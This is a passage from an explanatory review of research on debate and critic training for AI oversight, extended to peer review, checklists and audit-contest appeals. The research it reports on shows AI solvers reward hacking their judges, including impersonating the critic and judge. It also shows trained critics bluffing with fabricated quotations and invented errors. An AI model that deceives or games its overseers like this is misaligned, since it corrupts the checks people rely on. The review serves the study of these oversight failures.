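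This reward gives the critic no incentive to confirm that a solution is right. There is no penalty for losing or for writing a critique, so in the payoff model the critic should object whenever it has any chance of winning. The standard instructions told critics to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, which they often did early in training but rarely did later. They ended up attacking and nitpicking in the same way as critics told never to concede.

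An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), found that an AI judge became more accurate as the debaters trained. The debaters argued for assigned answers to questions about stories, and the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Kenton and colleagues instead let the solver choose its own answer, so training could also make the answers better or worse.

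### With and without a critic

Without a critic, the solver learned to win verdicts at the expense of solving problems. Its accuracy on problems kept out of training peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while the judge's verdicts became steadily more favourable. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. When the researchers rewarded the solver for correct answers directly, it reached 77.3%. Adding a critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between relying on the judge alone and knowing the answers:

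(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which, like the related Youden's index, is zero when verdicts carry no information. The coefficient fell steadily during training without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one.

One late solution from a run without a critic shows how hard the judge's task could be. In the problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile one at a time during the day, and the secretary types whichever is on top. Letter 8 was typed before lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The solver assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 might already have been typed or might arrive after some of the others were done. The judge accepted the solution,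 which also contained approving remarks in the names of the critic and the judge, such as "Bob can't find flaws", although there was no critic and the judge had not yet ruled.

About 90% of the solver's responses contained this kind of impersonation by the time training was 30% complete. The judge also checked less, and its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training.

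A critic could point the judge to the weak step in a solution. In one case, the solver had to find the minimum of an expression in three positive numbers. Its answer, about 15.86, required a certain sum to equal about 3.62. The critic replied in under 100 words that the sum could not take this value, because the three numbers would have to be roots of a cubic equation that has only one real root. The judge checked this and correctly ruled for the critic. The true minimum is about 15.97. In another case, the solver was right, but the critic alleged a contradiction in its treatment of a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

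A gain of two percentage points is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so it helps if training past that point does little harm.

The evidence for both effects comes from three runs without a critic, four with one, and a single run with true answers. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that the peak is higher with a critic, but acknowledge this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The runs with a critic also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so slower training may explain some of the delay in the judge's decline.

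It is also unclear how much the critic's training contributed. In preliminary tests, fixed critics did no better than no critic, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the two sides have to train together. But they also cite an experiment that imitated training by choosing the best of many drafts, in which adding a critic raised accuracy but optimising the critic added little.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

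In all of these results, the critic was penalised for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs with no limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won almost every case, because the judge favoured length. About two thirds of the solver's answers are right at the start, so many of those wins must have been undeserved. A solver that loses whatever it answers can learn nothing from the verdicts, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post with the same title as the paper that the solver's accuracy then collapsed.

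Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will normally lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. Their word limits were enough to stabilise training, but critics allowed 150 words used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the game.

The word limits may not leave a critic enough room to explain a subtle error. But peak accuracy was similar at all the limits, so on these problems 150 words seem to have been no more useful than 50. However, a solution to a competition problem often fails because of one bad step, while a flaw in a research paper may take a page to explain.

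Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that the critic also has an advantage because it goes second. It can adapt its attack to the solution, while the solver has to write something that will survive any attack. This worries them little because developers would discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who defends a client whether or not the client is guilty, and accept that it may lie if that leads to better solutions.

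That is reasonable if the aim is a better solver. But someone who wants to use the critic itself, for example to review papers, needs its objections to be true, and the solver's accuracy is a poor guide to whether they are. In one test, the researchers used a weaker judge and told the critic to mislead it. Throughout training, the critic reported arithmetic errors that did not exist and the judge kept accepting them, yet the solver improved about as much as with an ordinary critic.

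When the judge was weak, critics bluffed without being told to. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Critics with the standard instructions then relied mostly on bluffs, such as made-up quotations from the solution or false claims that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Allowing the solver a rebuttal raised its accuracy a good deal, nearly to the level seen with the ordinary judge and no rebuttal, although the rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations. With the ordinary judge, a rebuttal made no difference.

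Ignorance does not fully explain the critics' dishonesty. In a separate test, the researchers kept the solver fixed and used the true answers to reward the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge was too erratic to learn from, or changed its verdict too rarely. Some weak judges may hardly consider the critic's reasoning. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes judges that merely summarised it.

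### A parallel experiment in which critics learned to bluff

Another team trained solvers and critics at about the same time and got a less encouraging result, in which the solver improved but the judge became less reliable. The solver and critic were both versions of Qwen3-30B, the main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and the problems came from MATH, a set of school competition questions. With this judge, the solver was more accurate when trained with a critic than without one, but less accurate than when trained on true answers.

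In the longer of the two debate formats, the judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly, for instance as incomplete or below the standard of a proof. It had two turns in this format, and it learned to call the solution correct in the first and condemn it in the second, when the solver could no longer reply.

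A solver can improve even as its judge gets worse, as long as the judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It rejects most correct solutions, but Youden's index, the difference between the two rates, is still 0.25, so the solver is still rewarded more often for being right.

Kenton and colleagues think the two studies differ mainly because of the difficulty of the task. Their solver kept getting some problems wrong, so the critic always had real errors to find. The other team's model could already solve most of its problems and judge solutions to them, and Kenton and colleagues believe that team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words, for this reason. A critic that sees mostly correct solutions has few true objections to make, so it has to make false ones to win often.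 The limit may also have made real errors harder to find.

The limits on the critics are another likely reason for the difference. In the parallel experiment, the only cap on the length of critiques was the general limit on how much a model could write at a time. Its critic also always had the last word, but that alone cannot explain the difference, because the critic in the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues did too.

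A weak judge alone may be enough to teach critics to bluff. In the study by Kenton and colleagues, critics faced a weakened judge on hard problems with a word limit, and they still bluffed. When the other team replaced Llama with a judge as strong as the debaters, the decline was slower and less extreme, but critics learned the same habits. The published curves in that study come from a single random seed, and the two studies differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference mattered.

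### What predicts how a judge is exploited

Two studies from late 2026 examined this more closely. They trained small models as solvers, without critics, so their results apply to critics only by analogy.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested how deeply different judges could be fooled. He trained two small Qwen models on school word problems against eight judges, in 12 combinations. The judges saw no correct answers and ruled without written reasoning. Before training, Wang set each judge's cut-off so that it accepted 80% of right answers. He also measured its AUC, the probability that it scored a random right answer above a random wrong one. These are some of the results for the smaller solver:

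| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.74 | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.84 | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.89 | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.84 | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.83 | 27% | 89% |

Judges that were better at telling right from wrong at the start were deceived less by the end. Across the 12 combinations, the correlation between AUC and the final level of deception was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Larger judges did better within each family of models, but size did not predict performance well across families.

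How quickly a judge is fooled is harder to predict. In two comparisons that Wang had chosen in advance, the judge with the larger advantage in ability over the solver was fooled sooner, contrary to what one might expect, and in one of them it was fooled 3.5 times sooner. But 12 combinations were too few to separate the effect of this advantage from that of the judge's own ability. Only one of the judges was smaller than the solver, and it solved the problems about as well, so the study provides little evidence about judges that are clearly less able than the solver.

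The solvers did not become detectably more accurate in any combination. The wrong answers that won were usually fluent, ordinary-looking solutions. The strongest Qwen judge accepted one in which every step was right except the last, where the solver added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked which of a judge's weaknesses a solver exploits first. Some AI judges accept nonsense, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. A solver can learn such a trick only if it sometimes produces the text and the judge sometimes accepts it. The researchers therefore multiplied the two rates to get what they call exposure. In training with 256 responses per step, a trick that appears in 4% of responses and is accepted 30% of the time earns

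256 × 0.04 × 0.30 ≈ 3.1

rewards per step. A trick that the judge accepts 90% of the time but the solver produces in only 0.3% of responses earns about 0.7, so the less convincing trick should win.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first trick to spread was the one with the highest exposure. The trick that the judge accepted most often spread first in only six. If the solver still occasionally produced a trick that the judge accepted more often than the first one, that trick could later replace it. In the two runs where the researchers blocked the trick that had won, exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later.

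These tricks were so rare in the model's natural output that Lyu and colleagues had to plant them in its earlier training. Control runs without planted tricks showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The study therefore supports a rule for which weakness a model exploits first, but provides less evidence about how often exploitation would begin without planted tricks.

The rule would explain why length was the first weakness the critics found. Language models readily write at length, and the judge rewarded length, so both rates were presumably high. A trick that requires an unusual kind of argument would take longer to discover, even if it worked nearly every time.

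Difficulty probably affects solvers and critics in opposite ways, because cheating is most rewarded in both roles when honest work rarely succeeds. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems. Their algorithm compares each response with others to the same problem, so an accepted trick stands out more when most honest attempts fail. Honest critics rarely succeed when the problems are easy, as in the parallel experiment, because most solutions are right and there are few real errors to find.

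### Which results should hold for human judges

Critics should also learn not to concede when the judge is human, because they are rewarded whenever the judge rules against the solver, and a human judge will sometimes do so wrongly. They will probably also learn to write at length, since padding raised human ratings of reviews at NeurIPS. The effect of length may be smaller with human judges, however, because padding raised those ratings only modestly, whereas critics without a word limit won nearly every case before the AI judge.

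Human judges in a hurry may resemble the weakened AI judge more than the ordinary one. The ordinary judge could write thousands of words to check the algebra, while a busy chair may have only half a minute for each issue, and many issues are outside the chair's field. If busy chairs do resemble the weakened judge, a critic trained to persuade them would probably bluff, and the authors' right to reply would matter more than it did with the ordinary AI judge.

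The cruder tricks are less likely to work on people, who would probably notice a solution that quotes the judge's approval or an answer that consists of a single brace. Kenton and colleagues caution that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training, so oversight by people could fail in different ways.

Tests of whether tricks carry over from one AI judge to another give some indication of which tricks might fool people. Wrong answers that Wang's solvers learned to get past the weakest Qwen judge rarely gained much from a Llama judge, but those that fooled the stronger Qwen judges partly fooled Llama too. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) similarly found that models trained against judges that reason before ruling produced deceptive outputs that also scored well with other strong judges. Tricks that work on a careful judge may therefore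 be the ones to worry about with people. For example, a tired reader could easily miss one wrong sum in a fluent solution.

Unlike the judges in these experiments, people also change with experience. A person who has seen the same bluff 20 times may start to discount it, which would protect against that bluff but could also make them dismiss valid objections that resemble it.

One training run by Lyu and colleagues used 76,800 verdicts. At seven minutes each, the average pace of the scientists in Kim's study, people would need almost 9,000 hours to supply them. For this reason, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI judges to provide most of the reward, while people design the rules and audit the results. A critic would then mainly learn the AI judge's mistakes, and only testing people can show which of those mistakes they also make. Wen and colleagues ran such a test for solvers. To do the same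 for critics, researchers would show people true and false objections made before and after training, and measure how often they upheld each kind.

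## Procedures that make adjudication more or less accurate

A venue that cannot find better judges can still change its procedures. It can cap the length of objections, enlarge the panel or require a failing test as proof. It can also bring in an independent critic, add another round of criticism, give every reviewer the same checklist or allow appeals. Researchers have run experiments on independent critics, extra rounds and checklists. Appeals are routine in some fields, but almost nobody has published data on how well they work.

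### A critic and a judge who checks

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested whether a critic helps a judge that can already see the whole problem and the proposed answer. Every participant was an AI model. A stronger model attempted 976 programming problems or 120 ARC puzzles, and a weaker one judged whether each answer was right. Hidden tests and solutions determined which answers were correct.

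In one procedure, the judge read the answer and the solver's defence of it. In the other, a second copy of the stronger model also examined the answer and said whether it agreed. On the programming problems, the second copy was told that it would lose if it objected to a correct answer, so it had less incentive to object to every answer than the critics that Kenton and colleagues trained.

A judge who endorses a wrong answer has missed a real flaw, which is the counterpart of rejecting a valid objection. Rejecting a right answer is the counterpart of upholding a false one. The table gives both mistakes as shares of all verdicts:

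| Solver and critic / judge | Task | Wrong answer endorsed, no critic | With critic | Right answer rejected, no critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | programs | 16.0% | 8.7% | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 18.3% | 8.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 27.7% | 18.5% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | programs | 13.5% | 13.5% | 4.6% | 3.4% |
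| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | programs | 13.3% | 14.9% | 10.3% | 7.5% |

In the first three pairings, wrong endorsements fell by 7 to 10 percentage points as a share of all answers, so the critic mainly reduced false rejection. The drop is larger as a share of the wrong answers. In the first pairing, about 26% of the answers were wrong, and the judge endorsed roughly 61% of those without a critic and 33% with one. In the last two pairings, the critic did not detectably change the judge's overall performance.

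Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped only under two conditions. One was that the critic had to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when shown only the answer. In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, it was either slightly worse than the judge or less than one point better.

Second, the judge had to test what the critic said. Another AI model read a sample of the judges' correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had checked anything itself. With a critic present, the three successful judges had checked in 91% to 100% of cases. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of cases without a critic but only 31% with one, and the smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%. No person verified these labels, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gpt-oss judge's drop is too large to dismiss.

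One programming problem shows how a critic can help. The task was to build a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs from the problem statement and one trivial case, then approved a faulty program. The critic pointed out that the program accepted totals too small for any tree with the given number of nodes. The judge then came up with a three-node case that neither side had tried and found that the program's tree had a total of 5 when the input specified a smaller total.

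In another case, the gpt-oss judge also received a correct objection, that a program failed when its input was zero, but did not test it. The judge cited a special rule for zero that the program did not have and endorsed the program with 99% confidence.

Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show which matters more. With only five pairings, the pattern could also have another cause, such as general ability. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's advantage on a small set of labelled cases before relying on it, and an editor could do the same.

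### Better judges, instructions and replies

A critic helps a stronger judge less. Elasky and colleagues gave the first pairing's transcripts to a judge as strong as the critic. Without a critic, the score rose from 0.69 with the original judge to 0.81 with the stronger one, on a scale where 1 is perfect and right and wrong answers count equally. With a critic, it rose only from 0.83 to 0.84.

Telling a judge to check everything does not always help. The original instructions told judges to distrust the solver's defence and trace an example themselves. When there was no critic, the weaker judge in the first pairing scored 0.69 with those instructions and 0.77 without them. Removing the instructions therefore cut the critic's measured benefit from 14 points to 7.

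The judge had sometimes invented bugs to justify its suspicion. In one case, the solver and critic both correctly said that a program worked, but the judge claimed that a certain line would corrupt the data, even though the line above it prevented this. The gpt-oss judge, by contrast, did worse without the extra instructions, partly because more of its verdicts were in an unreadable format.

On the puzzles, judges who read the solver's defence as well as the answer rejected fewer right answers but endorsed more wrong ones. Compared with seeing only the answer, reading the defence cut the Opus judge's rate of rejecting right answers from 21.0% to 2.5% but raised its rate of endorsing wrong answers from 16.0% to 27.7%. The Gemini judge's error rates changed in the same directions. An author's explanation may therefore help judges dismiss false objections to sound work but make them more likely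 to miss real flaws.

In a preliminary test on the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues added a second solver instead of a critic. The second solver defended a separate answer. One judge did no better than with a single solver, and the other did worse.

The critics sometimes fabricated objections to correct answers, in 0.8% to 1.7% of all puzzle cases and 3.0% to 10.7% of programming cases. These fabrications made up about 3% to 8% of their objections for puzzles and 15% to 33% for programs. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false account of what a program does is easier to make plausible than a false rule for a puzzle with several worked examples. In describing a program, one critic left out a step that updates a counter, concluded that the program gave the wrong output, and repeated the same account after the solver pointed out the omission.

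Rebuttals did not make verdicts more accurate than the critic's first statement alone. In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. With the weakest judge, rebuttals changed 104 verdicts from rejection to endorsement and 28 from endorsement to rejection, which replaced one kind of error with the other. On the programming problems, stopping after the first criticism cut the cost of the first pairing by nearly two thirds.

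Authors' replies may still be useful despite this result, because nobody had trained these critics to win. A right of reply probably matters more when a critic has learned to bluff, as had some of the critics trained by Kenton and colleagues.

### Criticism of criticism

If checking a piece of work is easier than producing it, then judging a criticism may be easier than writing one. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, extend this idea to further levels, so that people who cannot judge a difficult answer might still judge a criticism of a criticism of it. (They are a different team from the Wen and colleagues who studied misleading programs.)

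The 32 participants had bachelor's degrees, and most had worked full-time as data annotators. They answered 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects, with up to 20 minutes per question. At the first level, a participant answered the question and explained their choice. At the second, another participant read two such answers, criticised them and chose an answer. At the third, someone read the two answers and two critiques of them, assessed the critiques and chose an answer. In two subjects, the experiment continued to a fourth level.

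The table gives the share of correct choices, with the average time in minutes in brackets:

| Subject | Own answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | One level further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% (18.4) | 58.1% (17.0) | 60.9% (15.8) | 67.2% (14.2) |
| Mathematics | 66.3% (14.6) | 82.5% (14.6) | 90.6% (15.5) | 93.8% (14.1) |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% (17.8) | 78.7% (13.9) | 84.4% (10.3) | – |
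| Figure puzzles | 65.0% (16.7) | 75.0% (16.0) | 79.7% (15.0) | – |
| Civil-service test | 69.7% (16.3) | 84.4% (15.5) | 85.9% (12.6) | – |

Accuracy rose at every level, and people usually took less time despite having more to read. Their confidence rose or stayed the same. Wen and colleagues conclude that criticism becomes easier to judge at each level.

The figures are weaker evidence for this than they look, because participants at later levels also had more help. Someone judging critiques had four earlier opinions and could pick the answer with the most support. To test for this, Wen and colleagues calculated how often the majority of those opinions was right. Participants were right more often than the majority, by 3 to 9 points in the five subjects, so they did more than count votes. But they could have done so by using the earlier work to solve the question themselves, without finding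 it any easier to judge a criticism.

A fairer comparison holds total effort constant. A critique of critiques requires two answers and two critiques first, so Wen and colleagues treat it as equal in effort to three separate critiques of one pair of answers. In mathematics, the critique of critiques was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 86.6% for a majority of three critiques. The two methods tied in Chinese reading, and the critique of critiques was 0.2 to 2.6 points more accurate in the other three subjects. Each subject had 64 questions, so one question is worth 1.6 points and most of these gains amount to a question or two.

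Counting the earlier work also increases the time required. In mathematics, a critique of critiques took 15.5 minutes, but the two answers and two critiques it built on took another 58 minutes.

Wen and colleagues then replaced the earlier human answers and critiques with ones from AI models, on harder questions where the models did better than the participants. The human results were:

| Questions and AI model | Own answer | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging critiques of critiques |
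|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, Qwen2.5-72B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's answers. Moving from answers to critiques raised accuracy by 2 to 8 points in three of the four settings, but the next level lowered it in three of the four. These differences are too small, given the number of questions, to show that a further level is harmful, but they give little support to the claim that each level is easier than the one before.

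In 10 of the 12 comparisons, people were more accurate than the AI output they were judging, by 1.6 to 8.6 points. This result is useful for supervising stronger models, whichever explanation is right. However, the models in these comparisons were weak by current standards, and nobody had trained them to mislead.

The study scored final answers but did not record whether each criticism was valid or whether the person judging it ruled correctly, so it cannot show whether an extra level leads judges to accept fewer invalid criticisms or reject fewer valid ones. A participant could choose the right answer while accepting a bad argument for it, or choose the wrong answer after correctly rejecting a criticism. A direct test would show people valid and invalid criticisms, with and without someone else's assessment of them, and ask only whether each criticism was valid.

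An extra level may also fail when everyone below it has made the same mistake. Wen and colleagues found that an AI judge, Qwen2.5-14B, was right about 97% of the time when it judged two correct critiques, 56% when one was correct, and less than 2% when both were wrong. People may be more independent, but Wen and colleagues did not publish this breakdown for human judges.

### Shared checklists

With a checklist, every reviewer answers the same questions, so fewer issues depend on one person noticing them. Liu and colleagues built one from past conference reviews and tested whether it made judgments of papers more consistent.

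An AI model kept only the claims in those reviews that could be settled from the paper itself, and removed details specific to one paper. A clustering program then grouped similar claims. The resulting questions can be broad, such as "Are baselines and SOTA comparisons adequate?" (SOTA means the best existing methods), or narrow, such as questions about particular data sets.

Liu and colleagues chose the level of detail by comparing agreement between reviewers of the same paper with agreement between reviewers of different papers. With 100 items, a second reviewer of the same paper raised the same item for about 16% of claims, compared with 6% for a reviewer of a different paper. This ten-point difference was the largest among the eight versions they tried for NeurIPS. Broader items produced more agreement, but more of it would have occurred between reviewers of any two papers.

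In the human trial, 20 participants each ranked two sets of three papers from NeurIPS 2021, one on making neural networks smaller and the other on resistance to adversarial inputs. Participants received the checklist for only one set, with an AI model's answers filled in for each paper. Liu and colleagues varied which topic came with the checklist.

Error was the share of pairs of papers that a participant ordered differently from the conference. It was 0.48 without the checklist and 0.22 with it. Random ranking would give 0.50, so participants without the checklist did little better than chance. Each figure comes from 60 comparisons, and the three comparisons within each ranking are not independent, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

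A judgment can match an earlier ranking and still be wrong. The conference's order came mainly from reviewers' scores, and a second committee might have ordered the papers differently. Liu and colleagues chose papers with clearly different scores, writing quality and citation counts to make the order less disputable. But popularity and citation counts don't reliably show whether a paper is sound.

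The checklist also came from reviews at the same conference. Participants may have learned from it what those reviewers cared about, which would improve agreement even if the reviewers cared about the wrong things. If NeurIPS reviewers gave too much weight to missing baselines, for example, a checklist full of questions about baselines would lead participants to repeat the mistake and still score well.

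Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe a paper's true quality. They define the target as the average opinion of all suitable reviewers working without a checklist. By that definition, a checklist adds bias if it reveals a fatal flaw that most reviewers would otherwise miss.

The trial also gave participants both a common list of questions and an AI model's answers for each paper, and the answers may have mattered more. A third group with a blank checklist would have separated the two effects. Reviewers who receive completed answers may not check them, so if an answer wrongly lists an experiment as missing, every reviewer could accept the same false objection.

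Simulations with AI reviewers show the trade-off between consistency and shared error. The learned checklist cut the scoring error of a three-reviewer committee by 58% on NeurIPS papers and 21% on ICLR papers. But it also shifted all the scores, and adding reviewers did not remove that shift. Committees without a checklist were equally accurate once they had about ten reviewers for NeurIPS papers and five for ICLR papers.

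Checklist questions may not need to be learned from past reviews. For a single simulated NeurIPS reviewer, the scoring error was 0.82 without a checklist, 0.25 with the conference's official checklist and 0.21 with the learned checklist. Most of the gain apparently came from having every reviewer consider the same broad set of questions.

None of these tests measured rulings on disputed objections. A checklist might reduce false rejection by prompting reviewers to look at a flaw that only one of them had noticed. It might also reduce false acceptance, but only if someone checks the answers.

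### Appeals in audit contests

Smart-contract audits have one of the most developed systems for ruling on disputed technical criticism. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, and it often controls a lot of money. In an audit contest, the owner of the code offers a prize pool, and many people search for bugs and submit reports. A judge decides which reports are valid, how serious each bug is, and which reports describe the same bug. The prizes depend on those rulings, so contestants have a strong reason to dispute them.

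*Judging*, a documentation page from Sherlock, a company that runs such contests, describes four stages. In the first, a group of judges with good track records rules on every report and marks duplicates. They have one day for each 100 reports, with a minimum of two days. Sherlock says these judges often get 90% of the reports right within a day, but does not explain on that page how it measured this. If "right" means matching the final ruling, the figure measures agreement with a later judge.

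A lead judge, who should be a leading security expert, then rules on the controversial reports and must explain each ruling. Sherlock's *Lead Judge* puts controversial reports at between 1% and 10% of the total. In exceptional cases, the lead judge may depart from a written guideline, but must name it and explain why. This lets the judge avoid an absurd result, but makes rulings harder to predict.

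Contestants then have 24 hours to flag rulings they think are wrong. Each appeal uses up some of their reputation points, while Sherlock's *Dispute Resolution* sets a fee of $1,000 for a first appeal in the company's separate bug-bounty scheme. Finally, the lead judge reviews all the controversial reports again, at about 20 a day. In an eight-hour day, that is 24 minutes per report, compared with the half-minute per issue that a hurried conference chair can spare.

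Appeals go back to the judge who made the disputed ruling. A company judge supervises but overturns a decision only if it is clearly wrong. An appeal can correct an oversight, because the contestant can point to the line of code that the original judge missed. It is less likely to correct a mistaken belief, because the original judge will probably apply the same belief again.

Code4rena, another contest platform, has a similar procedure. Under its *Post-judging QA (PJQA)* rules for contests starting on or after January 9, 2026, the owner of the code can question preliminary rulings for 48 hours, as can any contestant with a verified identity who submitted at least one finding. In earlier contests, only a smaller group of senior contestants could.

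Code4rena forbids contestants from contacting judges privately, so arguments go through the formal comment process. A judge who also enters the contest forgoes any award, and senior staff review judges' performance. These rules guard against favouritism and lobbying more than against honest mistakes.

Who may appeal affects which errors an appeal can correct. Contestants have a strong incentive to appeal when a judge rejects their reports, which helps correct false rejections. Someone else must challenge a false acceptance, perhaps the owner of the code or rival contestants, who lose part of the prize money to the false report. CodeHawks, a third platform, always lets contestants appeal rulings on their own reports, according to Cyfrin's *What are appeals*. To challenge rulings on other people's reports, they must meet conditions that include having at least a fifth of their own submissions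 found valid.

Sherlock is moving away from this format. In August 2026, it announced a service in which people and AI systems search for bugs together and an AI system judges the reports. Sherlock was still offering contests then, but its documentation now lists the contest rules under "deprecated, replaced by audit engine". The announcement gives no error rate for the AI judge.

### What a reversal rate can reveal

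Neither Sherlock nor Code4rena appears to publish how often appeals succeed across its contests. The closest figures come from one Sherlock contest on an upgrade to the Optimism blockchain network. Maurelian, in *[FINAL] Upgrade #1*, reports that 60 people submitted 314 reports and that appeals led to a second review of 32 of them. One finding that the judges had upheld as highly serious turned out to be a false alarm.

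That is one corrected false acceptance. The post does not report how many of the other 31 rulings changed, so the reversal rate may be higher than 1 in 32. Some appeals may also have been about how serious a real bug was. Changing a bug from "high" to "medium" may reflect a different standard rather than a factual mistake in the first ruling.

Even a complete reversal rate would be hard to interpret. Suppose two contests each produce 300 rulings and 30 appeals. In contest A, the judge is careful and another expert hears the appeals. In contest B, the judge is poor and hears the appeals personally:

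| | Contest A | Contest B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first rulings | 30 (10%) | 90 (30%) |
| Appeals against wrong rulings | 20 | 20 |
| Appeals against right rulings | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong rulings corrected | 16 | 2 |
| Right rulings spoiled | 2 | 1 |
| Reversal rate | 60% | 10% |
| Wrong rulings after appeals | 16 (5%) | 89 (30%) |

Contest B has the lower reversal rate but much worse judging. The reversal rate depends on how often the first judge was wrong, who appeals, and how willing the reviewer is to change a ruling. A fee or a short deadline for appeals would change the rate even if the judging stayed the same.

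If every reversal were correct, the number of reversals would be the minimum number of wrong first rulings. In contest A, that minimum would be 18 out of 300, or 6%, while 10% of first rulings were actually wrong. Two of the 18 reversals were mistakes, so even there the minimum is not fully reliable.

Reversals are more informative when a platform reports their direction. If most reversals turn rejections into acceptances, appeals are mainly correcting false rejections, or perhaps rewarding persistent contestants. Figures on who appealed and an independent check of some reversed rulings would help distinguish these explanations.

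A platform could learn more by giving a random sample of all its rulings to a second judge who does not know the first verdict. Suppose the second judge is right 90% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the first. The two would disagree on about 18% of rulings in contest A and 34% in contest B. The platform could use these rates to rank the two contests correctly by accuracy, and the rates would reflect mistakes that nobody appealed. They would not show which judge was right in a given case.
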